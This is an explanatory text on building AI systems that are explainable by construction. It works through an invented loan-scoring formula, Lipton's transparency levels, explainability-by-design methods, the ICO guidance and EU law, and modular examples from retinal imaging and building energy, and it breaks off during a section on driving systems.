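# Designing AI systems to be explainable by construction

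## What it means for a system to be explainable by construction

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is explainable by construction when its developers choose, name and test the parts that produce its output, so that a person can account for an output by pointing to the parts that computed it. The more common practice is to train a system for accuracy alone and look for explanations afterward, which researchers call post-hoc explanations. Researchers loosely use several terms for systems designed to be explainable, including "inherently interpretable", "intrinsic", "transparent" and "ante-hoc". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that machine learning papers often called models interpretable without defining the term. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still treats the formal conditions for interpretability as an open question, so a small worked example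 is a better place to start than a general definition.

### Models, systems and components

A trained model is a mathematical function whose numbers a computer has adjusted to fit examples. The developer picks the general form of the function, its architecture. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside it, the parameters, until the outputs come close to the right answers on a set of past cases. Suppose a bank wants to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and uses three variables: the debt ratio (debts as a share of available credit), the number of late payments, and the average age of the applicant's accounts in years. An invented model of this kind might be:

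score = 1.0 − 3.0 × (debt ratio) − 0.8 × (late payments) + 0.1 × (account age)

The weighted sum is the architecture and the four numbers are the parameters. An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.4, two late payments and accounts six years old on average scores 1.0 − 1.2 − 1.6 + 0.6 = −1.2. The logistic function, a standard formula, converts this raw score, or logit, into a repayment probability of about 23 per cent. Real credit scores are similar but more complex. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, has reported training its models by logistic regression, which produces formulas of this form, and gave interpretability as a reason. The inputs to FICO's models include the same three quantities, sorted into bands.

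The model is only part of what decides the loan. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and finds the boundary between "model" and "system" very unclear. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, and a system consists of the model plus other components, including those that handle inputs and outputs. At the bank, the system would include the program that fetches the credit record and calculates the debt ratio, the cut-off for the score, and the screen on which a clerk reads the result.

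It is unclear whether an AI system includes the people who act on its output. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions most regulators have borrowed, described an AI system as sensors, operational logic and actuators. Sun and colleagues point out that, on a strict reading, a program that computes a credit score is not an AI system, because the actuator is the bank staff who approve or refuse the loan. But the OECD's own diagram allows people to be actuators, so the program and the staff together form one hybrid system.

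The distinction between a model and the system around it matters for explanation. If a bank refuses an applicant after fetching the wrong person's record, a perfect account of the model's weighted sum doesn't help the applicant. Sun and colleagues describe a commercial case in which a recommendation model might estimate what a user likes, while separate business rules, such as paid promotions, determine what the user sees. They also cite a Chinese court that convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. The court held the developers responsible because components around the underlying model had elicited the obscene output.

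A component here is a part of a system or model that has a stated job and inputs and outputs that people can inspect separately. The program that computes the debt ratio is a component of the bank's system, and the term −0.8 × (late payments) is a component of its model. Developers can design for explanation at the level of the system or the model.

### Lipton's three levels of transparency

Lipton split transparency into three properties that people had been conflating: simulatability, which concerns the whole model; decomposability, which concerns its parts; and algorithmic transparency, which concerns its training procedure.

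A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. For the loan score, this means three multiplications and a short sum. With 300 variables, each step would be just as easy, but nobody could hold the whole calculation in mind. This is why Lipton denies that any family of models is inherently interpretable. A linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree (a branching series of questions that ends in an answer), may be harder to follow than a compact neural network, which passes numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units. "Simulate" can mean either following a single prediction or grasping the whole model. A tree twenty questions deep can have over a million end points, too many for anyone to read, but a clerk could still follow one applicant's path through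 its twenty questions.

A model is decomposable when a person can put into words what each input, parameter and calculation means. In the loan score, −0.8 means that each late payment lowers the score by 0.8, whatever the other values are. If a data supplier replaced the three inputs with three anonymous composites, each blended from fifty fields, the score would be as easy to compute as before, but nobody could explain any of its terms. The model would then be simulatable but not decomposable, unless simulatability is defined to include decomposability. This is a counterexample to the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), which treats the levels as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent.

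Even a weight with a plain meaning must be interpreted carefully, because it depends on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weakened immunity. Similarly, the weight on account age could shrink or change sign if the bank added the applicant's own age. "Older accounts raise the score" would be true of this formula without explaining why people repay.

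Algorithmic transparency is about training. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training converges on a unique solution, so two analysts who start from different initial values and use the same records will end with the same four numbers, provided no input merely duplicates another. This gives some reassurance to a bank that retrains its score every quarter. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks, whose training methods work well in practice for reasons that theory had not explained. The term's meaning has since shifted. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) follows Lipton's scheme but applies "algorithmic transparency" to a model whose process from input to output can be fully inspected. A large network with published parameters would arguably meet that definition but would still not meet Lipton's.

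### Built-in and post-hoc explanation

Suppose the bank swaps its formula for a neural network with 400 input variables and a million parameters. None of the three levels still holds. Its analysts can still produce explanations after training. They might fit a small linear model that imitates the network for applicants close to the one in question, retrieve the past applicants whom the network represents most similarly, or train a second model to write out reasons. Lipton counts all of these as post-hoc and grants that they have an advantage, since the bank gives up no accuracy to get them. He adds that people explain themselves in much the same way, because how someone makes a decision may be separate from how they justify it.

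The imitation gives the analysts a description of one model by means of another. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which argues for using interpretable models instead wherever the stakes are high, defines the common form of explanation as a separate model meant to reproduce most of what a black box does. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying difficulty to training. Ordinary training rewards only correct predictions, so it gives the model no incentive to form internal variables with human meanings. A post-hoc method may find some anyway, but it isn't guaranteed to.

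*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that generate text, proposes causal necessity as the test of whether an explanation is built in. An interpretable part counts as built in if it lies on the computational path to the output, so that changing the part changes the output. In the loan score, changing the −0.8 to −0.4 moves the applicant with two late payments from −1.2 to −0.4. The small model that imitates the 400-variable network fails the test, because changing a number in it changes none of the bank's decisions.

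A built-in part must lie on the path to the system's output, and developers must also have given it a meaning, or at least arranged for it to be readable, during development. The first condition is not enough because every working parameter of an ordinary network also meets it. Researchers who study finished networks do sometimes find a unit whose alteration shifts the output in a predictable way. Gao and colleagues reasonably class such work as post-hoc, because nobody gave the unit a meaning beforehand and the researchers had to establish one afterwards.

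Mixed designs are harder to classify. If the bank keeps its three readable terms and adds the opaque network's output as a fourth, changing the number of late payments still changes the score, so the readable terms remain on the path. But the fourth term could determine nearly all of the score. Gao and colleagues count designs with such a side channel as intrinsic and describe them as giving up some of the match between explanation and computation to gain capability. The path test alone cannot show how much of that match a particular design has lost.

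### Why it is also a matter of degree

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs treat being on the path, which they call "nativeness", as one of five conditions. They wrote their definition for Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, but the loan score can illustrate it. "Agreement" means that the explanation correctly predicts the effect of an intervention in advance. If Δ is the observed change in the output score and Δ̂ is the change that the explanation implies, then |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where ξ is a tolerance fixed in advance. For example, the readable term implies that removing one late payment from the applicant's record raises the score by 0.8. The formula gives exactly 0.8, so ξ can be zero here. "Validity" limits the interventions to states that training covered, which excludes a debt ratio of −5 because the resulting score would not be informative.

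The remaining two conditions concern the people who read the explanation. "Interpretation" holds when a variable's label accurately describes its contents. Madsen and colleagues imagine a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The explanation would correctly predict the effect of every edit but would still mislead its reader. "Coverage" means that the explained variables account for at least a set fraction ζ of the prediction, and that the remainder is reported openly. If the bank's sum had included a fourth, opaque term, its customers would want to know that remainder. Developers can set ξ and ζ more or less strictly, so a system can be explainable to different degrees. The definition is deliberately narrow, in that Madsen and colleagues promise reliable answers to specified questions about an output but do not claim that people can understand every unit in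 the network that computes the concept values.

In *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) reject the division of models into inherently interpretable and post-hoc explainable. They argue that every model is explainable to some extent, along a gradient without clear thresholds, and that a model's position depends on how well its available explanations work for the people who receive them. They concede that no metric yet measures this.

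Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, describe a "spectrum of opaqueness" and stress that different observers will place the same model at different points on it. They cite, among other evidence, a finding that people who look at a drawing of a decision tree tend to assume the top question is the most important, which it need not be. They also note that a very large tree is completely open but incomprehensible until a person or an algorithm extracts a few short rules from it. Those rules are post-hoc in the sense that they are extracted after training, but they come directly from the branches that compute the answer, and Sokol and Vogt argue that this origin matters more than the timing.

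That argument removes most of the conflict between the two views. A developer has to determine whether an explanation refers to parts that compute the output, which is a yes-or-no question. The developer also has to determine how much of the output those parts account for and who can understand their labels, which are matters of degree.

### Before, during and after modelling

Explainability methods also differ in when they are applied. *The Need for Standardised Explainability* (Benchekroun, Rahimi and colleagues, 2020) sorts them into pre-modelling, modelling and post-modelling, and *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) uses much the same stages as a guide for engineers. Pre-modelling methods give the data and input features meanings that people can check, modelling methods give the model a structure whose parts people can read, and post-modelling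 methods draw explanations from the trained model and present them.

The two groups disagree about what counts as pre-modelling. Benchekroun and colleagues include some techniques that perturb the inputs of an already trained network, because these techniques concern data. Kong and colleagues include only work that precedes training, which is a more practical rule for anyone planning a project. They also describe developers repeating the stages as explanations of a trained model expose faults in its data or design. The loan score shows why the early work matters so much. If the bank accepts the supplier's anonymous composites as inputs, no choice of model or later analysis of its weights will reveal what an applicant should change. Rizzo and colleagues accordingly want developers to treat explainability as a software requirement from the initial design onward.

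### Describing, understanding and taking apart

Developers can describe their system and take it apart and still be unable to say why it works. Describing a system means stating what its parts are and how they combine. Taking it apart means separating the parts, then running, altering or removing one and observing what changes. Understanding is harder to define, but it includes knowing why the arrangement gives right answers and where it is likely to stop doing so.

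Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) that being able to predict a system's output is necessary but not sufficient, partly because a person's mental model can match the outputs without matching what happens inside. People also can't confirm that the outputs always match by trying every input. Even a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2^100 possible values, or about 10^30.

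A model can be simple enough to describe completely and still be hard to understand. *Interpretability in ML*, an overview on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of a decision tree trained to recognise digits from the grey values of an image's 784 pixels. The tree was limited to a depth of three, so it had at most seven comparisons and used three for any one prediction. A person could work through it by hand, and an engineer could delete one comparison at a time and count the extra errors. It classified half the images correctly on both training and test data, but it was not clear why those pixels were the ones to split on. Another tree used features such as the number of corners in the digit. At least one of its comparisons made sense to a reader, because a 4 has more corners than a 7, but it was much less accurate than the pixel tree for the same number of comparisons.

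## Deciding what must be explained, to whom, and how it will be checked

If a bank's directors ask for a "transparent" lending system, its developers can't start building yet, because the word doesn't specify who wants to know what. A refused applicant may want to know whether the bank looked at the right records. The clerk who takes the applicant's call needs the same facts in different words, and a regulator may care more about ten thousand decisions taken together than about any single one. Developers therefore have to turn the request into a list of questions and establish, for each one, who asks it, which part of the system can answer it, and what result would prove the answer wrong.

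### From a scenario to a sentence

*A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-phase method for deciding what a system must explain, to whom, and how to check the explanations. The term "Explainability-by-Design" is modelled on "Privacy by Design", the principle that engineers should build data protection into a system from the start. The paper defines an explanation as a statement of details or reasons that helps its recipient understand a decision and, where necessary, act on it, for example by contesting it. In the first phase, requirement analysis, domain experts such as lawyers or managers study the regulations and business needs that apply to the system and list every explanation it must provide. In the second, technical design, a data engineer builds the software that produces those explanations.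 In the third, validation, people with a stake in the system judge whether the explanations suit their audience and serve their purpose.

Huynh and colleagues tried the technical phase on two cases, assessing credit card applications and allocating school places, which they designed with a credit reference agency and a local education authority. Neither partner could share real personal data, so the team simulated the decisions. One of the seven requirements for the credit card case shows how specific a requirement has to be. It has an identifier, cs-1b, and cites the data protection rule on automated decisions that it comes from. The explanation is for the applicant and must at least describe the automated decision and the main data points behind it. The requirement also includes a model answer, which tells the applicant that the bank used an automated scoring system that considers the application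 form and a credit score from an agency.

The engineer works backwards from the model answer, marking the words that differ from one applicant to the next, such as the name of the agency. The system must then keep a record from which software can retrieve those details. Huynh and colleagues use provenance, a history of the people, organisations, data and activities that led to a decision. They follow a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, in which each record describes an entity (such as a piece of data), an activity (a processing step) or an agent (whoever is responsible), and links show what came from what. The engineer then has four tasks:

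1. Write templates with blanks, for instance for an electoral-roll entry and the data provider that supplied it. The lending system logs the values as it runs, and software fills in the blanks when someone wants an explanation.
2. Write a query for each explanation that starts at the decision and follows the links back to the data that the model answer mentions.
3. Turn each sentence of the model answer into a grammatical tree with slots for the query's results. A small dictionary adapts the wording, so that the applicant reads "your credit score" and the bank's staff read "the borrower's credit score".
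4. Load all of this into a separate service that runs beside the lending system, and test it on sample decisions.

One resulting sentence tells the applicant that a salary record and a late payment affected the credit score, and gives a reference number for each. An applicant who has never paid late can dispute that record. Huynh and colleagues preferred this older kind of text generation to a generative language model because explanations required by law must be precise and not misleading.

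The credit card case took an estimated 29.6 person-days for 34 sentences, or about 6.5 hours per sentence. The school case took 3.2 person-days for 12 sentences, or about two hours each. The credit card figure includes some of the work of building the shared service, so the school figure is a better guide to the work of adding another application. Even so, it's probably too low for a newcomer. Three of the paper's authors did the engineering, and they estimated the time from the dates of their first and last code changes. They left out the time needed for legal analysis, validation and connecting the service to a live system. They had to revise earlier work 13 times, sometimes because an explanation needed a fact that the templates had never captured. For validation, they interviewed eight people from the credit agency and four from a school admissions team, but no refused applicants or disappointed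 parents. The people they interviewed were very positive.

The method records what happens around a model but does not explain the model itself. The query behind the late-payment sentence collects every credit record that the decision derives from, so it would list a late payment even if late payments had a weight of zero in the model. "Used" would therefore be a safer verb in that sentence than "affected". Huynh and colleagues suggest adding scores from post-hoc methods such as SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. A bank whose model is a weighted sum can log the exact value of each term with the decision instead of estimating it.

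### The British regulator's task list

In 2020 the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*. The guidance sorts explanations into six types. A rationale explanation gives the reasons for a decision, and a responsibility explanation identifies who built and runs the system and whom to ask for a review. The other types cover the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the system's impact on people. The guidance then sets six tasks for an organisation:

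1. Choose which explanations take priority, given the field and the effect on the person.
2. Collect and prepare data with explanation in mind.
3. Build the system so that it can supply the information these explanations need.
4. Translate the model's results into reasons that people can understand.
5. Prepare the staff who will use the system.
6. Decide how to present the explanation.

Huynh and colleagues compare their step-by-step workflow to this guide, but the two differ in scope. The workflow's technical phase takes the decision-making system as given and adds a service that explains it. The ICO's second and third tasks cover the choice of data and model, when developers can still prevent the zero-weight problem. The ICO also includes staff training, which matters wherever a clerk makes the final decision. However, Huynh and colleagues give validation its own phase, while none of the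 ICO's six tasks is devoted to it. A team could reasonably draft its questions from the six types and then write up each one in the form of cs-1b.

### What European law requires in December 2026

European Union law governs some of these questions, though the duties come from several laws with different start dates. The oldest is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making. Article 22 generally protects them from decisions based "solely" on automated processing, if those decisions change their legal position or affect them to a comparable degree. Where the law permits such decisions, people can demand human intervention and contest the result. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" comes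 from Recital 71, in the regulation's non-binding preamble.

The word "solely" leaves a gap in the rule on automated decisions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. The rule doesn't apply unless the employee is rubber-stamping the recommendation. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that handing over a complex formula is not enough, because people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

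Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act added a separate right to an explanation for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing creditworthiness. A person can ask the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR rule, Article 86 also covers a clerk's decision based on a system's output. Explaining the system's role takes more than explaining the model, because the applicant also needs to know whether the clerk was free to overrule the score.

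It is disputed whether Article 86 helps a refused borrower. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses a loan applicant as its example of someone who may hold the right. Górski argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) that Article 86 doesn't cover credit scoring, because under Article 86(3) it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. On this reading, the relevant rule is Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the credit assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. The wording favours Górski for loans that the directive covers, but other loans could still come under Article 86. As adopted in 2023, the directive required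 member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026.

The provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, has other duties before anyone applies for a loan. Article 13 of the AI Act requires it to design a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly, and to supply instructions for use. Article 11 requires technical documentation containing at least the information listed in Annex IV. This includes a detailed description of the system's elements, its general logic and main design choices, and how its software components build on or feed into one another. A developer who has divided a system into named components will already have much of this information. Smaller firms may provide the documentation in a simplified form under amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

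Articles 11 and 13 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI covered by product safety law, such as AI in medical devices. Legislators said they delayed the articles because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it is exempt from the act until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

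The postponement does not mention Article 86, so the right to an explanation became applicable on the act's general start date, 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were postponed, so it is unclear whether anyone can enforce the right before December 2027.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* credits Edwards and Veale (2017) with the point that an accurate attribution is not meaningful if the person receiving it cannot use it to contest, correct or object. Górski goes further and argues that the right to explanation should include a legal justification. Suppose an explanation tool reports that an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40 per cent towards a refusal. The applicant could use that as evidence of discrimination, but it doesn't show whether the bank was entitled to consider age. Górski's case rests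 on legal analysis and experience of building such systems, not on trials with applicants. A legal justification also can't replace an account of the computation, because a bank could offer a lawful reason that played no part in the score. The requirements should therefore include both: the model's parts should show what produced the refusal, and the bank's staff should explain why they may use that factor.

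### Five conditions as acceptance criteria

A requirement also needs acceptance criteria, the tests a system must pass before its buyer or owner accepts it. The five conditions from Madsen and colleagues can serve as these criteria. They apply to one kind of explanation and one set of changes at a time, so the requirement has to name both. For the bank, the explanation might be each input's contribution to the score, and the changes might be those to a single input within the range the training data covered.

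**Nativeness** requires the explained variables to be part of the computation that produces the output, so the reasons cannot come from a separate model that only imitates the bank's.

**Agreement** requires the predicted change in the score to match the observed change to within the tolerance ξ. This excludes explanations based on information that the network contains but does not use. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept in a network's internal values, but a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the network ignores the concept. Agreement also excludes explanations that hold only for tiny changes. For example, a score might fall by 0.1 for each 0.1 rise in the debt ratio up to 0.5, and by 1.0 for each 0.1 rise after that. At a ratio of 0.4, the local slope implies that a rise to 0.6 would lower the score by 0.2. The score actually falls by 1.1,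 so the explanation fails at any tolerance below 0.9.

**Validity** requires the altered inputs to be of a kind included in training. Analysts commonly measure a word's effect on a language model by replacing it with a blank or a random substitute. If training included no such inputs, the model's response may reflect only how it handles unfamiliar text. Madsen and colleagues avoid this by hiding words during training, so that inputs with missing words are familiar to the model.

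**Interpretation** excludes leakage, in which a variable carries information that its label doesn't mention.

**Coverage** requires the named concepts to account for at least a share ζ of the prediction. Madsen and colleagues write the output score as the sum of the concepts' contributions plus a remainder. That equation can be exact and still be useless as an explanation if the remainder makes up nearly all of the score. If the named concepts contributed −0.1 to a score of −1.2 and an opaque remainder contributed −1.1, the explanation would cover about 8 per cent. Developers also have to agree on how to calculate the share, since positive and negative contributions can cancel out.

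Madsen and colleagues trace each condition to a design decision in the language model they built to meet all five. Interpretation requires concept labels in the training data. Nativeness and agreement require a layer that routes the prediction through concepts, because without it nobody can calculate a concept's contribution. Validity for input explanations depends on training with missing inputs, and coverage depends on training penalties that keep the remainder from dominating the prediction. Developers who set these criteria after training may be unable to meet them.

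### One refused loan

The five conditions cover the model's part in a decision, but a refused applicant also has questions about the rest of the system. The invented applicant from the loan example has a debt ratio of 0.4, two late payments and an average account age of six years, which gives a score of −1.2. Suppose the bank approves applicants who score 0 or higher and a clerk confirms each decision.

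| Who asks | Question | Component that must answer | Result that would count against the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Did you use my records? | The program that fetches the credit record, and its log | A fresh search under the applicant's details finds a different record |
| Applicant | How much did my late payments count? | The late-payments term of the weighted sum | Setting late payments to zero changes the score by anything other than +1.6 |
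| Applicant | What would have got me the loan? | The weighted sum and the cut-off | The system still refuses with the suggested values |
| Applicant | Did a person really decide? | The approval step and the log of clerks' decisions | In thousands of cases, no clerk has ever departed from the score |
| Auditor | Did anything else matter? | The whole system | Changing only the postcode changes the decision |

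The question about getting the loan needs the most care. The bank can truthfully tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had no late payments, because the score would have been −1.2 + 1.6 = 0.4. "Fewer late payments" would be too vague, because with one fewer the score would be −0.4 and the bank would still refuse the loan.

Applicants also read more into such advice than it contains. Günther and colleagues imagine that a bank advises a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account to raise the balance to $14,000. She will naturally assume that a higher balance would also work, and that the advice will still hold in two years, when she has saved the money and is 34. With a complex model, either assumption can be false even though the advice is correct for the exact figures given. Günther and colleagues propose an "explanation card" that states the limits of the advice. Their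 example card, based on a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks and warns that this holds only if the applicant does not open a checking account.

The bank's formula guarantees that a lower debt ratio never reduces the score if the other inputs stay the same, but acting on advice about one input may change others. Suppose an applicant follows advice to lower the debt ratio by taking out a new credit card, which increases the available credit and brings the ratio from 0.4 to 0.3. That adds 0.3 to the score. But if the applicant had two accounts, the new one cuts the average account age from six years to four, which takes off 0.2. The applicant gains only 0.1, even though the explanation of each term was correct. To test such advice, the bank has to rerun the system on the whole record as it would look after the applicant had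 acted, instead of editing a single input.

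## Dividing the system into components

Sending each question about the refused loan to one component works only if the bank's developers have divided the system in the right places. Suppose the scoring program, the clerk's screen and the letter generator each count late payments from the raw credit record. If the scoring program counts a payment as late after 15 days and the letter generator after 30, the letter may quote a different number from the one used to calculate the score. Developers need a rule for deciding what belongs in each component and an exact description of what each one passes on.

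### One design decision per module

The best-known rule comes from ordinary programming. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a small program that builds an index. The program takes lines of text, forms every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. For example, "old red barn" also yields "red barn old" and "barn old red".

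One design has a module for each processing step (reading the lines, making the shifts, sorting them and printing them) and another that runs these in turn. The modules share tables in memory, so each depends on how the tables are laid out. In the other design, each module hides one design decision from the rest. Only the line-storage module depends on how the text is stored in memory, and other modules call it to get, say, the third character of a given word. Parnas listed five decisions that were likely to change and worked out which modules a programmer would have to alter if they did.

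| Decision that changes | Modules to alter if divided by processing step | Modules to alter if divided by hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing characters four to a memory word | Every module | Line storage |
| Indexing the shifts instead of storing them | Shifting, sorting, printing | Shifting |
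| Sorting the whole list in advance | Sorting, printing | Sorting |

Nobody can understand the printing module in the step-by-step design without knowing something about the other modules. Parnas thought the alternative design avoided this problem, but called that a subjective judgement.

At the bank, the decisions likely to change include the choice of credit agency, the definition of a late payment, the weights, the cut-off and the wording of letters. Under Parnas's rule, one component would count late payments, and the score, the screen and the letter would all take the count from it. An auditor can still read the definition, which is hidden only in the sense that no other component depends on it.

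Parnas's modules are meant for the people who build, read and change the code, so the two designs could produce identical running programs, as he pointed out. To explain one refusal, the bank needs boundaries that exist while the system runs, so that software can log the value that crossed each one and an engineer can change that value and rerun the rest. It also helps to place the boundary at a quantity that someone can check independently, such as a count of late payments, which a clerk can verify against the credit record.

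### Specifying an interface

In Parnas's preferred design, an interface consisted mainly of function names and the numbers and types of their inputs. That is enough for two programs to exchange data, but not for anyone to explain a decision from the data. A fuller specification for the late-payment count might look like this:

| Item | Specification | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | One count, with a reference number for each payment | A total that nobody can trace to the record |
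| Unit | Payments, not months in arrears | One payment three months overdue counts as three |
| Meaning | Payments more than 30 days late in the past two years | The score and the letter use different definitions |
| Uncertainty | Share of the applicant's lenders that report to the agency | The score treats a thin record as a clean one |
| Permitted values | Whole numbers from 0 upwards, or "no record" | A missing record becomes a zero |

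A check on permitted values won't catch every error in units. The loan formula expects the average account age in years. If the data supplier switches to months, the formula receives 72 instead of 6 for the applicant whose accounts average six years. This raises the score from −1.2 to 5.4 and the estimated probability of repayment from about 23 per cent to over 99 per cent. A rule that account ages must lie between 0 and 80 would accept 72, so the data must include the unit as well as the number.

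### What changes when components are learned

A programmer can write a counting rule that matches its specification exactly, but a learned component only approximates what its developers want, so its specification must include how often it errs and on what kind of data. *Beyond Monolithic Models* (Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola, 2026) suggests that the interface should state statistical properties such as calibration. If a component is well calibrated, then, for example, about 80 per cent of the predictions to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent turn out to be correct.

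Learned components also make it harder to confine a change to one module. Schuler and colleagues cite a maxim from research on machine learning systems, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". When developers retrain one component, its outputs shift, and the next component receives inputs unlike those it learned from. This can happen even if the format, units and stated meaning of the outputs stay the same. Developers of a learned system therefore have to test whether a change stays inside one module, which Parnas could establish by reading the design.

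### A tissue map between the scan and the diagnosis

In *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) from DeepMind, Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London describe a system they built to read optical coherence tomography scans, which are three-dimensional images of the retina made with near-infrared light. One neural network handles variation in how different machines render tissue, and another handles variation in how a disease appears in different patients.

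The first network turns the raw scan into a tissue map, which labels each point as one of 15 classes of anatomy, disease or image fault. The team trained it on 877 scans, with tissues outlined by hand on about three of each scan's 128 slices. The second network takes only this map as input. It gives probabilities for several diseases and recommends urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only. The team trained it on the first network's maps of 14,884 scans, paired with clinical labels. They trained five copies of each network and combined the results, partly because ambiguous regions of a scan may allow several plausible maps.

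On 997 new patients, the system recommended the wrong referral in 5.5 per cent of cases. The two best retina specialists, working from the same scans without other information, were wrong in 6.7 and 6.8 per cent. The team also trained an end-to-end network, which goes from the raw scan to the referral with no map in between, and its error rate was also 5.5 per cent. On this task, the readable intermediate step did not measurably reduce accuracy.

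The division proved useful when the team switched to a scanner from another manufacturer. The original system made the wrong recommendation for 46.6 per cent of 116 patients. The first network had wrongly labelled unfamiliar-looking tissue as extra retinal layers, and its five copies drew very different maps, which a clinician could have seen on the screen. The team outlined tissues in 152 scans from the new machine, retrained the first network on the old and new scans together, and left the second unchanged. This required no new scans with confirmed referral decisions. The error rate fell to 3.4 per cent, or 4 of the 116 patients, though the number of errors is too small to show that the system did better than on the original scanner. In a smaller trial on a third type of scanner, retraining with six outlined scans reduced the error rate only from 16.4 to 9.8 per cent.

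A clinician can compare the tissue map with the scan and see whether the first network misread it. But the second network is also a deep neural network, and the map doesn't explain why a pattern of tissue led to an urgent referral. De Fauw and colleagues also acknowledge that one label per point may omit information that other diagnoses need, such as fine texture. They suggest adding more labels or continuous measurements to the map, which would give the second network more information but leave the clinician more to check.

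### Heat flows between parts of a building

The quantities passed between components can also come from an established science. *Explainable AI for Engineering Design* (Geyer, Singh and Chen, 2021) predicts a building's energy use with separate learned models for its parts. Models of the walls, windows, roof and floors predict heat flows, models of the zones inside turn these into heating and cooling loads, and further models predict the energy that the building's systems consume. Each value passed between models is an engineering quantity with a unit. The models together form one deep neural network, so a heat flow that an engineer reads is one of the network's own internal values.

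Geyer and colleagues compared this arrangement with a single conventional model, measuring both against a physical simulation of each building. On randomly generated shapes, the component system's average error was 3.76 per cent, against 5.88 per cent for the single model. The gap was much wider on more realistic designs, where the errors were 4.96 and 12.72 per cent. These designs differed in structure from the training data because they had a roof at an intermediate level. The component system accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in energy use between designs (an R² of 0.94), and the single model for 71 per cent. The component system probably did better because even a building with an unfamiliar layout is often made up of the kinds of walls and windows that the component models have already learned.

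The internal values also had to be accurate to be useful as explanations. Their R² against the simulation was 0.92 to 0.99 for heat flows through the building's outer parts and 0.78 to 0.93 for the zones. An engineer therefore has more reason to trust a figure for one wall than a figure for one zone. The predictions show, for example, that morning sun on an east wall causes a daily peak in July, and that cooling demand jumps after a weekend with the system switched off.

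Information in this system flows in only one direction, from the walls to the zones to the equipment, although in a real building the equipment also affects the zones. Geyer and colleagues cut some of these feedback loops and found that the loss mattered less than the gain from matching the model to each design. They expect the method to work in other engineering fields but haven't shown it. Agreement with a simulation also doesn't establish how well the system would predict real buildings' energy bills.

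### Modular and end-to-end driving

Driving is a harder case because nobody has a complete list of what a driver needs to know. In the traditional design, one module detects objects, another predicts their movements, a third plans a path and a fourth controls the steering and brakes. Engineers can inspect what passes between the modules and trace a mistake to its source. In a literature review, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, Kapse (2026) notes that the detector typically passes on only a box around each object and a label. If a pedestrian is looking at a phone and stepping backwards, a box labelled "pedestrian" leaves out both details, and the planner can't recover them.

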